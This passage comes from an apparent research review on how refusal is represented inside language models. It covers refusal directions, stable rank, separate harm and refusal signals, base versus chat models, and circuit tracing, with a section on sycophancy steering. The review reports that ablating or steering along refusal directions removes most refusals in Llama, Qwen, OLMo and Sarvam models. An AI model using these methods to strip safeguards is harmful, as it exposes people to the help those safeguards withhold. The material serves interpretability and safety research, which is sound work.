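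The order of events is less certain than this description suggests. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a difference of the same relative size will look larger in late layers. The classifiers also transferred unequally from the early layers onward, so the activations for the two kinds of prompt already differ there. The reason for a refusal may first affect the wording in late layers, even if information about it is present much earlier.

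Adding either direction to the control prompts made the models refuse more often, which supports the claim that both are related to refusal. The effect was strong in the further-trained Llama model, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma.

### Teaching varied refusals

Different reasons for refusing may have a common direction because models are built that way, or because developers train them on refusals that all sound alike. Labunets investigated the second possibility in OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, using the stable rank to measure how concentrated refusal is. To compute it for a set of activations, take the activation for each refused prompt, subtract the harmless average, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. The stable rank is

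sr(M) = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

Stable rank is the total squared length of all the rows divided by the largest amount of that total that lies along any one direction. Suppose four rows each have length 2, so the total is 16. If they all point the same way, all 16 lies along one direction and the stable rank is 1. If two point one way and two point in a perpendicular direction, at most 8 lies along any one direction and the stable rank is 2. Stable rank is therefore 1 divided by the largest share of the total that lies along one direction. If the percentages that Maskey and colleagues report are shares of squared length, they correspond to stable ranks of about 2.1 for over-refusal in Llama and 1.3 for refusal of harmful requests.

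A short calculation shows why the first word of a refusal could matter. During training, the model's error on a refusal that begins with token r is −log p(r), where p(r) is the probability it gives that token. Let w_k be the vector in the output matrix for token k. A small step that reduces the error directly would move the final activation along

w_r − Σ p(k) w_k

where the sum runs over all tokens. The first term pulls the activation toward the chosen opening, and the second pushes it away from what the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the first term is identical for every prompt, whether it concerns fraud or explosives. Varied openings pull different prompts in different directions.

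Training changes the model's parameters directly, but not its activations, so Labunets measured how a single small training step changes the activations. Training toward refusals moved the middle-layer activations toward the refusal side of the difference-in-means direction, and training toward other text moved them the opposite way. For refusals, the changes had a stable rank close to that of the refusal activations, between about 1 and 3 for 60 prompts, but the match in direction was only partial.

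Next, he paired 80 fixed prompts with 1 to 16 different refusal openings, without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients, which describe how each activation should change to reduce the error, rose with the number of openings. It was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, so the wording affects more than the layers just before the output.

He then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the number of openings, and compared them at the first point where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation had a weaker effect on their refusals. When he followed two versions through training, ablation lowered refusal by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. With only 40 questions, those drops are 22 and 15 refusals.

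This is the best evidence that uniform training concentrates refusal, because the questions stayed the same while the refusals varied. In another experiment, he selected sets of harmful prompts whose reference answers had more varied openings, and found that ablation worked less well on these sets. This evidence is weaker because he hadn't trained the model on those answers, and its own refusals remained much more uniform. The prompts in these sets may simply have been more diverse.

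Stable rank doesn't fully determine how well ablation works. The versions of OLMo-2 1B released from successive stages of chat training have similar stable ranks and closely aligned refusal directions. Yet ablation was much less effective in the first version, which developers had trained only to imitate example answers, than in the later ones.

### Different training methods

Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods of teaching a model to refuse, applying each to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second adds written reasoning to the examples, explaining why a request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains the model to prefer good answers to bad ones.

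In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the similarity between the first two fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 in the late layers.

The methods also differed in how the separation between harmful and harmless prompts changed across layers. In Llama and Qwen, with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, the separation relative to the size of the activations peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. Training with reasoning produced a gradual rise with no sharp peak. Gemma was an exception, since ORPO produced its strongest separation in late layers.

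In Llama, patching individual components showed that an attention head at layer 30 had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and that it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the feed-forward block at layer 31 had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly over the tested components after both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. The result therefore depends on both the base model and the training method.

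These differences affect how well steering works. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma and measured how often it complied with disguised harmful requests. In the version trained with reasoning, steering at layers 22 to 26, where the separation was large, reduced compliance by 18.8 percentage points, but steering at the layers with the largest patching effects reduced it by only 5.8 points. In the version trained with supervised fine-tuning, the reductions were 8 and 4.6 points. In Llama, modest steering severely damaged the general ability of both versions. It lowered accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero in the supervised fine-tuning version, and from 31.5% to 4% in the version trained with reasoning.

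The comparison doesn't completely isolate the training method. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so the team trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while supervised fine-tuning and training with reasoning shared a set of 20,000. Supervised fine-tuning still gave a direction more similar to ORPO's than to the one from training with reasoning, so the difference in prompts can't explain why training with reasoning gave the least similar direction. The written reasoning might explain it, because it changes both what the model learns and how its answers begin, with reasoning about the request instead of a stock apology.

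### Whether uniform training explains the single direction

The training experiments make it unlikely that the geometry of refusal is a fixed property of language models. Labunets made the geometry less concentrated by changing how refusals begin, and Nguyen and colleagues obtained different directions from the same base model. Training on uniform refusals may also help explain why a single direction works much better in some released models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, than in others, such as Llama-3.2-3B. This is a guess, because researchers rarely know what refusals developers used.

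Stock phrases could explain some of the overlap between the directions for different kinds of refusal. In the experiments by Son and colleagues, the shared direction favours "sorry" at the final layer, as we would expect if refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety began the same way in training. But the directions for these two kinds of refusal are most alike much earlier, between a quarter and halfway through the network. A shared opening can explain this only if training on it also affects those earlier layers, as the gradients in OLMo-2 1B suggest it might.

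Other evidence suggests that refusal training builds on something already in the base model. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, ablating the direction found in the base model stopped most of the chat model's refusals. That direction existed before chat training, so the stock refusals used in training can't have created it, though they may have strengthened its connection to refusing. This explanation doesn't apply equally to every model, because the base model's direction had little effect in Gemma-2-9B, and Labunets found no effective direction in the base version of OLMo-2 1B.

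Uniform wording therefore probably makes refusal more concentrated, but no experiment has shown that it is the main cause. The most direct test would be to train one larger base model several times on the same harmful requests, varying how the refusals open in some versions and the reasons they state in others, then compute a direction from one set of requests and ablate it on another. Labunets computed and tested each direction on the same prompts, so those results don't show whether varied training also changes how well one direction works on new requests.

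## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse as separate steps

A difference-in-means direction may represent harm, refusal or both. To tell which, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. If the model recognises harm in one step and decides whether to refuse in another, a single direction may describe only part of the process.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

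Zhao and colleagues first removed the template tokens that follow a request and measured how often three chat models still refused harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal with the tokens | Refusal without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process these tokens. This can explain only part of the result, because without the tokens all three models still refused most of the requests they had refused before. Removing the tokens also removes the cue that the user's turn has ended, so a model may refuse less often because it continues the user's text instead of answering it.

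The team then compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They scored every other activation h by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

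At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had positive scores on average and harmless requests that it refused had negative ones, so the activations there group by harm. At the last template token the signs reversed, so the activations group by whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

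Llama-3 refused the harmless question "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" On this account, the model's activations at the end of such a question usually resemble those for harmless requests, and the refusal arises afterwards. Further training can also separate recognising harm from refusing. Models trained on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests answered new harmful requests too, but the harm score at the end of the request hardly changed.

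Many requests did not fit these averages. Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm score into a classifier by averaging it over layers. The classifier correctly labelled 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused. Of the harmful requests that the models had answered, it correctly labelled 93.9% in Llama-2 but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. In the latter two models, the score at the end of the request therefore classed more than 40% of these harmful requests as harmless. The models may have answered them because they failed to recognise the harm, so these cases are not evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply.

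The choice of prompts may also have helped. The refused harmless requests and some of the answered ones in the average come from XSTest, so the two groups share a style. But a shared style can't explain why the same refused requests fall on the other side at the last template token.

The team also computed separate directions for different categories of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions. This roughly fits the bottleneck hypothesis, which predicts that several representations of harm lead to a more uniform representation of refusal.

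### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, it did so 94% of the time at the best layer, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The effect was much weaker in Llama-2 and Qwen2. The two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2. But both can cause refusal, so ordinary steering doesn't show whether they do different things.

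Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion task to separate the effects of recognising harm from those of deciding to refuse. They describe a request to the model and ask it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A model that finds a request harmful normally declines it, but in this task it should answer in the affirmative.

For harmless requests, Qwen2 normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved its answers toward "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction seems to make negative replies more likely whatever the question.

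The comparison isn't quite even, because the team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template. Part of the contrast could come from this difference in position. But the team had also tried adding the refusal direction to only the tokens before the question, and it had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers. Comparing the two directions at the same position therefore still supports the claim that they play different roles.

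Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% in an initial test but none in a stricter one that matched the size of the push and included a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models.

A more sceptical argument, from a forum post, is that the refusal direction tracks the tone of a text rather than its danger. The evidence comes from 20 sets of four sentences, which differ in whether the subject is harmful and whether the sentence is an instruction or a statement. In nine models, whether a sentence was an instruction or a statement accounted for much more of the variation along the direction than whether its subject was harmful.

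The sample is small, and the direction came from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", so it may differ from a direction computed from requests. A statement about bombs also contains no request for the model to refuse. The argument is still a good reason to match the phrasing of harmful and harmless prompts before computing a direction from them.

### How much moral knowledge refusal uses

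A model that can recognise harm may also represent fairness, honesty and other moral matters. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of this information affects refusal in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training.

The experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Patching activations from one request into the run for the other shifts the coordinates along both the refusal direction and a judgement direction. The judgement direction separates the model's activations before it gives an approving moral verdict from those before it gives a disapproving one.

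Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to a moral subspace, a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral texts. The measure is

R(k) = effect of patching the top k moral directions / effect of the full patch

so a value of 0.5 means that those k directions reproduce half of the full effect.

| Moral directions patched | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
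| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgement keeps growing as the patch covers more of the moral subspace, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three directions. Patching a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as much as patching any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses the model's recognition of harm and little of its other moral knowledge.

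The evidence that the two curves differ is still weak. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, and a related comparison of the effects on judgement and refusal gave a difference of 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs. The levelling-off is better supported, since it appeared in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later, although the result from the later pairs alone was uncertain.

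Even if the levelling-off is real, the harm direction alone reproduces only a third of the full patch's effect on refusal, so most of the relevant difference between the paired requests remains unidentified. The experiment also measures a coordinate rather than whether the model refuses, and this kind of difference seldom changes OLMo-3's behaviour. In a test with requests of increasingly harmful intent, it refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones.

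An ablation experiment suggests that moral judgement and refusal aren't fully separate in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at layer 16 and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, and the model still refused every request it had refused before. Removing any of five random directions instead changed no outcomes. Either moral judgement affects refusal, or the judgement direction overlaps with something else that does.

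Removing the refusal direction at the same layer unexpectedly raised the number of refusals to 78, because the model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. A broader edit, which stops components from writing the direction, eliminated refusal in this model. As in the layer-by-layer experiments, the result depends heavily on how researchers remove the direction.

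### A narrow channel with many contributors

Activations at the decision token vary in far fewer dimensions than those at the words of a request. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal component, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This measure equals 15 if the variance is spread evenly over 15 components, and 1 if one component holds all of it. At the decision token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with more than 30 at content tokens in each model. Some of this drop is expected because the decision token is the same in every prompt.

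The narrowness makes some geometric evidence hard to interpret. A random direction in a space of 14.7 effective dimensions has an expected projection of about

√(3 / 14.7) = 0.45

onto any three-dimensional subspace. In OLMo-3, known moral directions projected between 0.40 and 0.47 onto the moral subspace at the decision token, no more than we would expect by chance. If moral directions don't stand out there, a low projection for the refusal direction can't show that refusal has no moral content.

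The same caution applies to the refusal and judgement directions, whose cosine similarity at OLMo-3's decision token is 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, partly because random directions there can reach 0.41. But in about 15 dimensions, roughly three in ten random pairs would have a similarity within 0.10 of zero. The low similarity therefore gives no sign of a link, but it doesn't show that the model keeps the two directions apart. Directions also have fewer ways to differ at the last template token, which may contribute to the high similarity that Zhao and colleagues found between refusal directions for different risks.

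Many components contribute to the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how much each attention head in OLMo-3 adds along this direction, after correcting for what it adds along other directions. The largest contributor, a head at layer 16, accounts for 11.7% of the total. The top ten heads account for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of the overall contribution at the decision token.

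The top ten heads are spread over layers 11 to 16, and one of them writes against refusal. None simply copies the harm direction. This is strong evidence against the location claim for OLMo-3, because many components in several layers jointly produce the direction. However, the count covers only what heads write directly, so a head that gates or amplifies others could matter more than its own share suggests.

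### Llama uses more than harm

The same patching experiment gave a different result in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 12, patching the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. In this model, refusal and judgement seem to depend on much the same moral information.

The contrast with OLMo-3 is smaller at matching depth, since OLMo-3's figures at layer 12 were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral subspace reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone. With only 19 pairs, the result doesn't establish whether refusal uses as much of the moral subspace as judgement does. The models may therefore differ by degree rather than fall into two types.

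Ablating Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on a set of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B had little effect on moral judgement. Llama's refusal direction therefore either carries information that the model also uses for moral judgement or lies close to directions that do.

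The two models also differ in timing. Patching harmless content into a harmful request lowered Llama's refusal coordinate at layers 8, 12 and 14 but had almost no effect at layer 16, where it still affected OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that refusal is determined earlier in Llama. Restoration experiments by Lee and colleagues point to a similar range in Llama, between layers 10 and 18.

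However, patching harmful content into a harmless request did raise Llama's refusal coordinate at layer 16. At that depth, the model can apparently still move toward refusal but no longer moves away from it, an asymmetry that a single commitment layer can't fully describe.

### A harm signal that works only when repeated

If recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, something must carry information from the first to the second. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for this link in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. In this mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

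Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. Evidence from Sarvam-30B suggests that this isn't caused by a failure to recognise harm in the other language. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages were very similar, with cosine similarities of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts was larger in English, though, so recognition isn't equally strong in every language.

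The harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates refused from answered requests, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar value in Llama-2. The difference between refused and answered requests grew steadily toward the last layers, while separation along the harm direction peaked at layer 9.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the network. To follow its effect, they passed the activation at each layer through the model's output matrix, as though that layer were the last, and calculated the log-probability of a refusal token.

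| Layer | Without the added signal | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

They describe the effect as fading within about two layers. The decline looks slightly slower in their figures, where the increase is almost intact at layer 12, about a third of it remains at layer 14, and none remains at the output.

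When Kompella and Mahajan added the same direction again at every token the model generated, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusal about 13% of the time. They conclude that refusal in this model builds up over the course of generation and can't come from a single pass.

However, the single-pass test tracks the score of one token, while the repeated test counts refusals in complete answers. Even without steering, the token's log-probability at the output was −38, so it had almost no chance of appearing at that point. A change in so small a probability is weak evidence of how the model would eventually answer. A fairer test would add the signal once, let the model finish its answer, and count refusals.

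Even when repeated, the signal restored refusal less often at later layers (93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14). Later layers seem to use the harm direction less, perhaps because the information has already moved elsewhere. Adding the direction that separates refused from answered requests produced refusal in at most one of five attempts, so a direction can clearly distinguish the two kinds of request without reliably causing refusal.

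Kompella and Mahajan studied the late part of the process by estimating how each block affects the refusal token. The experts in the last layer pushed most strongly toward refusal, and the attention in that layer pushed against it almost as strongly. Halving the attention's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. The model therefore answers some harmful requests even though much of the mechanism for refusing them is active.

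The experts may also help explain why refusal varies between languages. For each language, the team identified the ten experts at each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of shared experts divided by the number on either list. The overlap between English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at layer 18. The model seems to recognise harm in a similar way across languages, but how it turns that recognition into refusal seems to depend more on the language.

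The comparison of expert use is correlational, so it doesn't prove that different experts cause the uneven refusals. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had a late block pushing toward refusal and attention pushing against it. The team ran that model without a reasoning stage, so they didn't test whether its refusal builds up during generation.

### Whether the direction exists before chat training

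If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, a model could learn to recognise harm from ordinary text and learn to refuse later. Arditi and colleagues found evidence that fits this order. On harmful prompts, base models' activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction about as well as the chat model's own activations did, but on harmless prompts they did not align with it. The team stated that base models don't refuse harmful requests, and suggested that safety training repurposes a representation base models already have.

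*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Ablating the refusal direction in the base versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B eliminated nearly all refusals. Chat training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in these two models.

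The results for the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, were less clear. Ablation didn't stop its base version from refusing, and steering with a direction from the base model often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Its developers collected the training text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas the other two models may have learned refusals from chatbot transcripts on the web. Readers of the post also pointed out that developers of recent base models filter the training text or add synthetic instructions. Some "base" models may therefore already have had some chat training.

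Transcripts can't be the only source of refusals, because LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia-12B, trained on an older collection of text, refused 13%. A base model may have learned from fiction and other writing that assistants sometimes decline. But there is little evidence that refusals in these models depend on the direction that chat training later uses.

Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction in the OLMo-3 base model. The base model's difference-in-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the refusal direction, which is low but above the 0.070 that comparable random directions rarely exceed. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints, so the two directions weren't gradually converging.

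The moral subspace's similarity to its final pretrained form rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999 by the end. The first stage of chat training then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly changed it. In OLMo-3, then, moral knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while the refusal direction comes mostly from chat training.

This result seems to conflict with the evidence from Qwen and Gemma, but a low similarity doesn't mean that the base model lacks the chat model's direction. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts in a base model differ by 1 unit along the direction that chat training will use for refusal, and by 6 units along an unrelated topic direction. The base model's difference in means is (1, 6), and its cosine similarity with the pure refusal direction (1, 0) is

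1 / √37 = 0.16

If the base model's occasional refusals depend on the first number, ablating the chat direction will stop them all. But ablating the base direction in the chat model removes only 0.16², or about 3%, of a signal along the refusal direction.

A refusal direction from the chat model can therefore work well in the base model even if the base model's direction does almost nothing in the chat model. Kissane and colleagues controlled refusal in the base version of Gemma-2-9B with a direction from the chat version, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the base direction had little effect in the chat version.

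Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern at an intermediate stage of training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, adding the base model's direction to a version trained only on example answers raised refusal of harmless prompts from 0.01 to 0.85, but ablating it left refusal of harmful prompts at 0.99. As with the directions in a refusal cone, a small overlap can be enough for adding to work but not for ablating. In the final chat version, adding the direction raised refusal of harmless prompts only to 0.08.

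Models may still differ in how much they learn before chat training. The base version of OLMo-2 1B hardly refused at all, and Labunets found no effective direction in it. For OLMo-3, a more direct test than comparing directions would be to ablate the chat model's refusal direction in the base model and see whether any of the base model's refusals disappear.

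## Tracing what feeds the direction and what it feeds

Ablating or adding a refusal direction changes how often a model refuses, but it doesn't show how earlier layers compute the coordinate along that direction or how later layers turn it into an answer. Steering might also work through different connections from those behind an ordinary refusal. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) investigates these questions in Qwen2.5-7B for both refusal and sycophancy, a form of compliance in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

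### Edges and how to score them

Every block in a transformer reads the sum of what earlier blocks wrote. Researchers can treat each term in that sum as a separate connection, or edge, from the block that wrote it to the block that reads it. Corrupting an edge changes what one block receives from another, while all other blocks still receive the original output. A circuit is a set of these edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu considered 260,956 in the part of Qwen2.5-7B that leads up to layer 15.

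Testing each edge with its own run would take too long, so they estimated the effects with a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It compares a clean run, in which the behaviour occurs, with a corrupted run, in which it doesn't. If an edge carries z in the clean run and z′ in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

(z′ − z) · g

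where g is the gradient, the rate at which the outcome changes with the reading block's input.

A gradient from the clean run alone can be misleading. Suppose a refusal score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a coordinate goes from 0 to 4, then stays at 1. If the coordinate is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, the gradient at 8 is zero and the edge looks irrelevant, although corrupting it would end the refusal. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two runs. Here, the gradients at 1, 3, 5 and 7 average 0.125, and multiplying by the change of −8 gives the true effect, −1.

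These estimates rank the edges, but researchers still have to test whether the top-ranked ones work as a circuit. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use two scores, in which m is the measured outcome:

F = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

N = [m(clean) − m(circuit removed)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

F is the circuit's faithfulness, computed with clean values on the circuit's edges and corrupted values on all others. N measures the loss when the circuit's edges take corrupted values and everything else stays clean. A circuit counts as faithful if F is at least 85%, following Hanna and colleagues.

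The two scores can differ greatly, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing both ways. If either of two edges can cause refusal alone, a circuit containing just one of them has an F of 100% and an N of 0%. If refusal needs both, the scores are reversed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, the effect of patching a component doesn't limit the size of the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. This is because the effect of patching depends on how much the component's value differs between two runs, while the effect of ablation depends on its value in one run.

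### What feeds the coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a difference-in-means direction from layer 15 and measured refusal by the log-odds that the answer opens like a refusal. On 64 held-out harmful prompts, the log-odds averaged 4.943, a probability of 99.3%. Ablating the direction at layer 15 alone, at every prompt token, lowered the log-odds to −4.064, or 1.7%. Ablating it at every layer lowered them to −12.642, or about 0.0003%.

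Ablating the direction at one layer is therefore enough to make a refusal opening unlikely, but it produces only about half of the total drop in log-odds. The rest must involve the direction at other layers. Later layers may write it again, or layers before layer 15 may use it.

To find what feeds the coordinate, the team used an ordinary run on a harmful prompt as the clean run. The corrupted run used the same prompt with the direction ablated at every layer. The outcome was the sum of the layer-15 coordinates over all prompt tokens. A circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the candidates, had an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90%. Every edge in the circuit lies on a complete path from the start of the network to the coordinate.

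That circuit is very small, but it doesn't fully explain how a harmful request leads to refusal. Both runs contain the same request, so a component that recognises malware and writes only along a separate harm direction could produce the same output in each. Its edges would then score zero, even if refusal depended heavily on them. The team therefore claims only that the circuit reconstructs the coordinate after an ablation, not that it shows how the model forms the coordinate from the request.

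### Restoring one coordinate

The restoration test used a different and larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which don't have to form complete paths. The team gave these edges their corrupted values, then restored either the layer-15 coordinate or the whole layer-15 state at every prompt token.

| Condition | Log-odds of a refusal opening |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges removed | −9.734 |
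| Edges removed, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Edges removed, whole state restored | 4.943 |

Restoring the coordinate recovers

(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

of the lost signal, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.7% to 97.6%. Removing random sets of the same size hardly changed the log-odds, which stayed between 4.55 and 4.70. The last row is a check on the method, since later layers receive exactly their usual input once the whole state is back.

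This is the strongest support so far for the mediation claim. In most steering experiments, researchers choose how far to push the coordinate in an otherwise normal model. Here, the restored value is the one the undamaged model computed for that token of that prompt. The rest of the layer-15 state stayed damaged, yet only 5.8% of the lost signal was not recovered. The restorations by Xu and colleagues also used changes of natural size, but on only 13 selected cases. The direction here also comes from averages rather than optimisation, which makes it less likely that restoring it activated a dormant pathway.

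Removing the edges also seems to have done more than zero the coordinate. It lowered the log-odds to −9.734, well below the −4.064 from ablating the direction at layer 15. The removal either pushed the coordinate below zero or changed other parts of the state. If it changed other parts, they mattered little once the coordinate was restored, which favours mediation.

The main weakness is that the test creates an artificial corruption by erasing the refusal direction, so restoring the coordinate along that direction is likely to repair much of the damage. Suppose refusal strength is the sum of two numbers, one along the refusal direction and one along a harm direction, and a harmful request raises each by 5. Ablating the refusal direction lowers the sum by 5, and restoring the refusal coordinate recovers all of it. Switching to a harmless request lowers the sum by 10, and restoring the refusal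 coordinate recovers only half. The mediation claim is about the second case, but the published test resembles the first.

Another limitation is that the measure covers only the first token of the answer, so the 94.2% may not hold for complete answers. With the 3,000 edges removed, the log-odds of −9.734 correspond to a probability of about 0.006%, yet the model still refused 20.3% of the prompts when it wrote full answers. With the direction ablated at every layer, it refused 6.3% in one test and 31.25% in another. Some refusals must therefore begin with other words or emerge later in the answer. Kompella and Mahajan also concluded that refusal in Sarvam-30B builds up as the model writes.

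### What the direction feeds

To trace the computation after layer 15, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model away from refusal at every token of the prompt and answer. They treated the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. Steered and unsteered answers soon diverge, so they gave both runs the same partial answer and compared the most likely next tokens wherever these differed.

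A circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.12% of the candidate edges after layer 15, had an F of 87.05% and an N of 99.69%. The team then had the model write full answers to 64 harmful prompts while controlling which edges carried the effect of steering.

| Edges that carry the steering | Refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 98.44% |
| All | 3.13% |
| Only the circuit | 9.38% |
| Only a random set of equal size | 98.44% |
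| All except the circuit | 98.44% |
| All except a random set of equal size | 7.81% |

The circuit transmits nearly all of the effect, and steering fails without it. This evidence is better than the first-token results because it covers whole answers. But the two runs differ only in the steering, so the search can't detect edges that matter for ordinary refusals if steering doesn't change them.

The team also combined the 699 edges before layer 15 with 10,000 later edges, which they found by ablating the direction instead of steering with it. This two-stage circuit had a faithfulness (F) of 85.61%, compared with 71.10% for a circuit of the same size chosen in one search from input to output. When only the selected edges kept their clean values, the model refused 90.63% of prompts with the two-stage circuit and 51.56% with the one-search circuit. A one-search circuit with complete paths needed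 21,605 edges to reach similar faithfulness.

Layer 15 therefore seems a useful place to divide the computation, although another layer might work as well. The result doesn't show that the coordinate is the only link between the two halves, because the first half passes its entire layer-15 state to the second.

### Sycophancy and the difference between steering and behaviour

For sycophancy, the team could compare an artificial change with a natural one. They asked the model each question twice, once telling it to be sycophantic and once telling it not to be. They also computed a direction from its layer 20 activations, averaged over its answers.

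Steering along this direction looked much like steering refusal. A circuit of 2,998 edges had an F of 91.63% and an N of 99.68%. Steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4.

The team also studied the difference between the two instructions without intervention. They measured how much more the model favoured stored sycophantic answers over ordinary ones under the first instruction than under the second. They then replaced parts of its layer-20 state under the first instruction with the corresponding parts under the second.

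| Part replaced | Share of the natural shift removed |
|---|---|
| Coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.73% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.51% |
| Whole state | 80.80% |

The coordinate accounts for less than a third of the shift, even though steering along the same direction changes behaviour a great deal. The effects of the coordinate and the rest of the state need not add up to the whole shift, but the rest of the state matters more.

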